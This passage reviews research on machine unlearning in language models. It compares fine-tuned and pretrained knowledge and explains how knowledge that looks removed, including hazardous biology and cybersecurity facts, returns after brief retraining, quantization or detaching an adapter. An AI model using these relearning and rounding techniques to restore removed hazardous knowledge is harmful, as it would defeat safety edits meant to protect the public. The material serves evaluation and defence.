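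The starting accuracy wasn't always matched either. Ma and colleagues kept only celebrity questions that the model answered correctly, while its answers about the invented authors had an overlap of 0.88 with the reference answers. Kawakami and colleagues chose celebrities the model knew well. Such choices can matter a good deal, because unlearning difficulty also varies within one model. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) used a model's internal structure to select hard and easy forget sets. Across five methods, the hard sets lowered unlearning effectiveness by 14.1 points and the easy ones raised it by 3.3.

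Recency alone seems a poor explanation for why added knowledge would be easier to remove. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on the same four datasets in different orders, then removed one of them, a set of safety refusals. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and method, removal was slowest when the model had learned the refusals last. With gradient ascent on an eight-billion-parameter Llama, the refusals' average log-probability fell by 2.9 when they were learned last and by 7.2 to 14.9 when other training followed. One possible reason is that gradient ascent pushes only weakly against answers the model is nearly certain of, as it may be just after learning them. The experiment doesn't refute the hypothesis, because refusals are a behaviour rather than a set of facts and every stage was fine-tuning,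 but it does show that the most recent training isn't always the easiest to reverse.

The evidence for isolation is stronger. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) taught three models 862 facts about 100 invented people by training all the weights. They varied only how the training texts presented the facts, then tried to remove about 100 of the facts. Their measure is 0.5 when the facts to be removed and the facts to be kept disappear at the same rate, and higher when removal is more selective. The table gives averages over the three models and four unlearning set-ups.

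| Training texts | What they removed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| One fact per text, in three wordings | Random facts | 0.64 |
| All facts about a person woven together | Random facts | 0.50 |
| All facts about a person woven together | Everything about 12 people | 0.55 |
| All facts about a person, in separate sentences | Random facts | 0.61 |

The models learned all of these invented facts through fine-tuning, yet selective removal largely failed when the texts mixed facts to forget with facts to retain, so facts can become entangled without pretraining. Training on several wordings of each fact made removal work as well or better in 44 of 48 comparisons. The models knew those facts better at the start, so greater familiarity doesn't always make a fact harder to remove.

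A cleaner test would train a model from scratch on invented people, placing some in pretraining and adding others later through an adapter, with the same kinds of text and number of repetitions for both. *Behemoth* (2026), which proposes training on fully synthetic data, raises the possibility that fine-tuning stores facts differently from early training, which is a reason to run this test. In the existing comparisons, invented facts added by fine-tuning are usually easier to damage than well-known real ones, but without such a test, it is unclear whether the timing of the training is the reason.

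### Removing adapter knowledge and reading benchmarks

The practical claim is useful to the hospital with an unwanted drug handbook in its adapter. The adapter was probably trained on each dose a limited number of times, and GEMMU's invented subjects were also added through LoRA, so the easier case applies. The hospital can expect removal to spare the model's general ability. The other forty-nine handbooks are at greater risk, because the adapter learned them in the same way and in much the same format.

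Facts in a real handbook are also more connected to the base model's existing knowledge than facts about an invented author. An entry on aspirin relates to pharmacology that the base model learned in pretraining, and the model may already know the usual dose. If it does, removing that dose from its answers means removing pretrained knowledge, which is harder. For facts that only the adapter supplies, the results of Wu and colleagues suggest training on several wordings of each fact and keeping material from different publishers in separate texts as a precaution.

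Most benchmark scores deserve more suspicion when the goal is to remove pretrained knowledge. According to *LACUNA* (2026), early tests targeted material such as the Harry Potter books, but researchers could not control how much of it a model had seen. Later benchmarks used synthetic data. Six of the eight earlier benchmarks for image-and-text models that Chew and colleagues list test knowledge added by fine-tuning. They argue that such benchmarks may overstate how well unlearning methods would remove pretrained knowledge, and the comparisons above support this.

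Implanted facts are still useful because researchers can retrain the model without them to see what it should look like after unlearning, which they can't do with real facts. A method that fails on implanted facts is unlikely to do better on facts about a celebrity. But implanted facts are the easier test, so a method that beats others on them may not keep its lead on real ones. The neuron-pruning method MANU beat ascent with retain loss on a benchmark of fictional people, but ranked below it on GEMMU's real subjects for both models. GEMMU also tuned each method separately and tested on unseen images, so the source of the knowledge may only partly explain the reversal.

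## Does removed knowledge stay removed?

Suppose the hospital can't retrain its adapter and uses an approximate method to remove the drug handbook. Afterwards the model gives none of the handbook's doses, however staff word the question. This is weak evidence that the doses are gone, because staff see only the answer the model scores highest, and the correct dose could still be stored with a lower score.

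In the two-score example, an adapter that returns (1, 0) for drug A makes the model answer 5 mg. If unlearning moves the scores to (0.45, 0.55), the model answers 10 mg, and the fact counts as forgotten on every test question. But a later change that adds 0.06 to the first score and subtracts 0.06 from the second makes the model answer 5 mg again. Ordinary forgetting left similar traces in the twenty-fact test, where models that failed every question about a fact had typically kept 69% of the gain in its log-probability.

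Researchers therefore use other tests. A relearning test measures how much of the removed knowledge returns after brief retraining. A quantization test measures whether the knowledge stays removed when the weights are stored with fewer bits. Researchers also inspect what the removal changed inside the model.

### What returns after brief retraining

Retraining a model on the forget set can teach it the material again, so a high score afterwards doesn't prove that the knowledge survived unlearning. One solution is to give the same training to a model that never saw the data, for comparison, as Shilov and colleagues did for biology. Another is to retrain on one part of the forget set and test on a different part that shares as little information with it as possible.

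Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, used a simpler design that makes methods easy to compare. They gave every unlearned model the same small amount of training on forget-set texts, with the same settings. The knowledge to be removed came from pretraining, and they measured it with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and cybersecurity, where guessing gives about 25% accuracy. The table shows accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B.

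| Method | Biology, after unlearning | Biology, after relearning | General knowledge, after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.8% | – | 65.7% |
| RMU | 32.9% | 69.4% | 64.7% |
| Negative preference optimization | 52.9% | 69.4% | 62.9% |
| Direct preference optimization | 64.1% | 69.8% | 64.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% | 24.7% | 26.8% |
| LoKU | 23.4% | 24.8% | 25.3% |

Five methods, including the first three in the table, had removed some biology knowledge without ruining the model. With all five, the model regained at least 97% of the accuracy it had lost. With gradient ascent and LoKU, it regained almost nothing, but only because these methods had also destroyed its general knowledge. A test on the forget set alone would have ranked these two methods as the most durable.

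A model's accuracy after relearning is as important as the accuracy it gains from relearning. Ataee and Triantafillou report the gain, averaged over biology and cybersecurity. The model unlearned with direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, gained 5.9 points, compared with 27.4 for the RMU model. This smaller gain doesn't show that its unlearning was more durable. It gained less because it had forgotten less, and the two models ended up with almost the same accuracy.

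The test has no comparison model that never knew the material, so some of the recovery could be new learning. However, RMU had also lowered accuracy on a small set of biology questions that the model was supposed to keep, from 77.5% to 60.0%, and retraining on the forget texts brought it back to 77.5%. This suggests that the retraining mostly undid the edit rather than teaching the model both sets of answers. The test used only one amount of retraining, and more might have changed the ranking.

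*BLADE* did well in tests that only prompted the model. On the smaller of two Llama models, prompts written to recover the forgotten answers worked for only 2% to 3% of TOFU questions. But after one round of retraining on the forget set, *BLADE*'s overall score fell by 69% on average, compared with 61% for PDU, the strongest competing method. Each setting was run only once.

The overall score is a harmonic mean of three numbers: general performance, one minus the probability of the forgotten answers, and one minus their overlap with the reference answers. A 69% fall in this score therefore doesn't mean that 69% of the knowledge came back. Such a fall takes a typical score of 0.80 to about 0.25. If general performance stayed at 0.60, the probability and the overlap could both have risen to about 0.81, or one could have risen to about 0.89 while the other stayed near zero. BLADE also started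 from a higher average score than PDU, so the two ended closer together than the percentages suggest, at roughly 0.25 and 0.30.

The paper's explanation is that the method changes the model only enough to hide the answers. Training stops raising the model's uncertainty at a token once it reaches 70% of the maximum. This limits damage to other knowledge but probably also makes the edit easy to reverse.

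### Edits that are harder to reverse

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, investigated why forgotten knowledge returns so quickly. They collected a model's internal vectors for the forget texts and found the directions, or components, along which these vectors vary most. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation, and many minor ones accounted for the rest. Unlearning mainly changed the dominant components, and brief retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change. Changes along the minor components were much more likely to remain.

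A plausible reason is that the dominant components carry what the forget texts have in common. If an edit mostly switches off a shared feature such as "this is a question about a dose", retraining on a few doses can switch it on again for all of them. Changes specific to one dose have no such shortcut. In a simplified model, the share of an edit that T steps of retraining reverse along a component with variance σ² is about

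1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where c is a constant. If cσ²T is 3 for a dominant component, retraining reverses 95% of the edit there. Along a component with a hundredth of the variance, it reverses 3%. The formula assumes that the network responds almost linearly to small changes in its weights, and that the retraining texts vary along the same directions as the forget texts.

Minor Component Unlearning removes the average vector and the dominant components before computing the unlearning loss, so that the loss acts on the minor components. It can be added to RMU or to MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of the feed-forward layers away from their original directions. It also works alongside CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from the gradient.

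The tests again used knowledge that Llama-3.1-8B had learned in pretraining. Xiao and colleagues made the model unlearn the whole forget set, retrained it on 80% of that set, and asked it about the other 20%.

| Test and base method | Without the new method: before → after retraining | With it: before → after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, RMU | 28.7% → 54.6% | 28.8% → 53.9% |
| Cybersecurity, MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 25.9% → 31.6% |
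| Biology, MLP Breaking with CIR | 22.1% → 29.7% | 22.8% → 26.4% |

The most striking result, in the second row, partly reflects a difference in how much the two models had forgotten before retraining. The new method cuts the rise in accuracy after retraining from 17.0 to 5.7 points, but the model without it started at 20.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing, and could return to 25% without any knowledge. Their final accuracies differ by 5.6 points.

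The other two rows compare models that started with almost the same accuracy. In these rows, the method lowered accuracy after retraining by 0.7 points for RMU and by 3.3 points for MLP Breaking with CIR. The 3.3-point reduction is small, but it brings the model's accuracy close to chance.

The broader idea of avoiding shared directions has better support than the method's own contribution. CIR, which also avoids shared directions, lowered biology accuracy after retraining from 58.8% to 29.7% when added to MLP Breaking without the new method. In a control experiment, removing random directions instead of the dominant ones gave about the same results as CIR alone. The method's benefit also depends on how many components it removes. On biology, removing only two gave 36.7% after retraining, which is worse than not using the method, while removing between 4 and 32 gave 24% to 26%. Nobody seems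 to have run this comparison on facts that an adapter added.

Removed knowledge can also return when nobody is trying to recover it. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on unrelated tasks undid unlearning. A hospital that updates its model every year would do such training anyway.

### How rounding can bring knowledge back

Many organisations quantize a model before use to save memory. A simple method divides the weights into groups and rounds each weight w to the nearest multiple of a step Δ:

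Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), with Δ = (largest weight in the group, ignoring sign) / 2^(N−1)

where N is the number of bits. If the largest weight is 0.8, the step is 0.1 with four bits and 0.00625 with eight. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 0.230 to 0.238:

| | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 0.230 | 0.238 |
| 8 bits | 0.23125 | 0.2375 |
| 4 bits | 0.2 | 0.2 |

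Rounding to four bits erases the edit to this weight. A weight that moved from 0.248 to 0.256, however, would cross a rounding boundary and jump from 0.2 to 0.3. If the weights are spread evenly, a change of 0.008 crosses a boundary for about 8% of them, so rounding enlarges the edit in those weights and cancels it in the other 92%.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested unlearning on models fine-tuned on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books. The knowledge to be removed had therefore been added by fine-tuning, though apparently without adapters. The table shows how closely the models' continuations of passages from the books matched the real text, on a scale from 0 to 100.

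| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Ascent with retain loss | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Ascent with KL penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Negative preference optimization with retain loss | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| Negative preference optimization with KL penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |

Models unlearned with some protection for the retain set kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% at four bits across both datasets. These percentages compare each model with the original at the same precision, which matters because four-bit storage also lowered the original's score on questions about the books from 59.4 to 36.8. A hospital that quantizes its model may therefore also lose facts it wanted to keep. Two more advanced quantization methods, which use sample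 texts to reduce rounding errors, restored about as much of the news articles as simple rounding did.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to the small learning rates that unlearning methods use to protect other knowledge, which produce edits small enough for rounding to cancel. They tried a higher learning rate on only the parts of the model that mattered most for the forget set. The books then mostly stayed forgotten when the model was rounded to four bits, but the side effects could be severe. In one case, the score on a test of factual knowledge fell from 6.7 to zero.

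### Merged and separate adapters

Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, put the edit in a LoRA adapter instead. They trained the adapter on Llama-2-7B with the same two datasets, merged it into the model, and quantized the result. At four bits, these models kept more of the knowledge they were meant to keep than models unlearned by training all the weights. On the books dataset, using negative preference optimization with a retain loss, the score for retained knowledge rose from 50.17 with full training to 58.10 with the adapter.

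Privacy also improved. One measure compares how easily an attacker can recognise the forget texts as training data in the unlearned model and in a retrained model, with zero meaning no difference. For ascent with a KL penalty on the books, this measure moved from −25.68 to −5.86, while the model's memory of the books stayed near zero. The most prominent gains are therefore in retained knowledge and privacy rather than in forgetting.

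Abitante and colleagues attribute the result partly to LoRA concentrating the edit in a few directions. That can't be the whole explanation, because merging a low-rank matrix BA into W normally changes every weight. A simpler explanation is that LoRA changes the weights by larger amounts, since it tolerates a higher learning rate and the constant α/r can enlarge the update further. In the example above, a change of 0.06 instead of 0.008 would move about 60% of the weights across a rounding boundary. The earlier experiment with higher learning rates also supports this explanation. Abitante and colleagues searched over ranks, scaling constants and learning rates for settings where unlearning survives quantization, so a hospital can't assume that every merged adapter will do as well.

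*DurableUn* (2026) seems to contradict this. It reports up to 18.9-fold recovery of forgotten knowledge after quantizing the weights of a separate adapter, and that merged models behave differently. This ratio can't be compared directly with the rise from 21% to 83% in the earlier study, because a ratio can be large when little knowledge was left at first. For example, a rise from 1% to 18.9% would be 18.9-fold.

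The two results are compatible because they quantize different numbers. Merging first gives Q(W + BA), where the size of the step depends mainly on W. A larger edit then crosses more boundaries. Quantizing the adapter separately gives

W + Q(B)Q(A)

and now the steps depend on B and A. Suppose a column of B is (−0.8, 0.04). With four bits the step is 0.1, and the column becomes (−0.8, 0). Making the column ten times larger also makes the step ten times larger, so (−8, 0.4) becomes (−8, 0). The smaller entry disappears either way. Enlarging the edit protects it in a merged model but not in a separately quantized adapter. This follows from the rounding formula and may not be the only cause of the recovery in *DurableUn*.

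A hospital should run its forgetting tests on the files it will use, after any merging and quantization, because a good result at full precision is weak evidence that a four-bit version has forgotten the same knowledge.

### Looking inside the model

Inspecting a model's internals can help explain these results, though it doesn't directly measure whether a fact is gone. TRIAGE uses squared gradients, as LoKU does, to measure how sensitive the model's loss on a set of texts is to each weight. It compares these sensitivities before and after unlearning for three sets of texts: the forget set, closely related texts to be kept, and general text. After RMU, the sensitivities for Llama-3.1-8B changed by 7.1% on the forget set, 6.0% on related texts and 0.2% on general text, so even this fairly selective edit affected related knowledge almost as much as its target. For gradient ascent, the change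 was largest on general text, at 15.3%, which fits the collapse in general knowledge.

Models with a larger change on the forget set tended to regain more in the relearning test (rank correlation 0.65 across 11 models), which makes sense because a method that changes nothing leaves nothing to regain. Ataee and Triantafillou say that a change in sensitivity could reflect removal, suppression or a new way of reaching the same answer.

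A very small change is also ambiguous. On TOFU, most methods barely altered the measurements, and Ataee and Triantafillou suggest that removing a few fine-tuned facts may need little change. But forgetting the invented authors should raise a model's perplexity on text about them, and perplexity stayed almost the same, so many of these runs probably removed very little.

Activation patching tests which internal changes cause an unlearned model to lose an answer. Researchers run the original and unlearned models on the same question, copy some of the original's internal activations into the unlearned model, and check whether the old answer returns. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* and found that unlearning by fine-tuning mainly changed how the model retrieves knowledge, especially in the last feed-forward layers,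 and left much of the stored knowledge in place.

In the key-value account of feed-forward layers, unlearning can suppress an answer without erasing it. Suppose a value vector adds (1, 0) to the scores of two possible doses of drug A when its key matches the question with a strength of 1. If unlearning lowers the match to 0.1, the layer adds only (0.1, 0), and the other dose can score higher. The value vector hasn't changed, so anything that strengthens the match again brings back the answer. Patching is weaker evidence that the unlearned model still holds the answer, because the activations are copied from a model that knows it and may carry it with them.

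*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) compares a model's internal vectors before unlearning, after unlearning, and after brief retraining. It classifies forgetting as reversible or irreversible, and damage as mild or catastrophic. After the retraining, many models that had seemed to forget returned close to their original state. Irreversible forgetting doesn't by itself show that unlearning succeeded, because a badly damaged model is also hard to restore.

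### Detaching the edit

If an edit is stored in a separate unlearning adapter, as with LUNE, anyone who can detach the adapter gets the old answers back without any training. *BLADE* lists this as an advantage because it simplifies debugging and later deletion requests. Merging the adapter into the model stops anyone from detaching it, but the merged model can still relearn the old answers, and rounding can still weaken the edit.

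Exact deletion doesn't have these weaknesses, because it leaves no edit to detach, round away or reverse by brief retraining. As expected, the retrained model in the quantization study scored 14.3 at full precision and 13.6 at four bits.

A retrained model also avoids revealing that records were deleted. If an unlearned model is unusually uncertain about one patient but normal about everyone else, that suggests the hospital removed that patient's records. On the smaller Llama model, *BLADE* reports privacy scores between 50 and 88, and treats any positive score as a sign that nothing leaks. Zhang and colleagues, however, interpret large deviations from zero in either direction as poor privacy, because such deviations distinguish the unlearned model from a retrained one.

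If the hospital cannot retrain, it should keep test questions about the removed handbook and ask them again after every later fine-tuning run, merge or change in numerical precision. For a legal deletion request, it would first need to check that it may keep those questions, since their answers contain the doses it had to remove.
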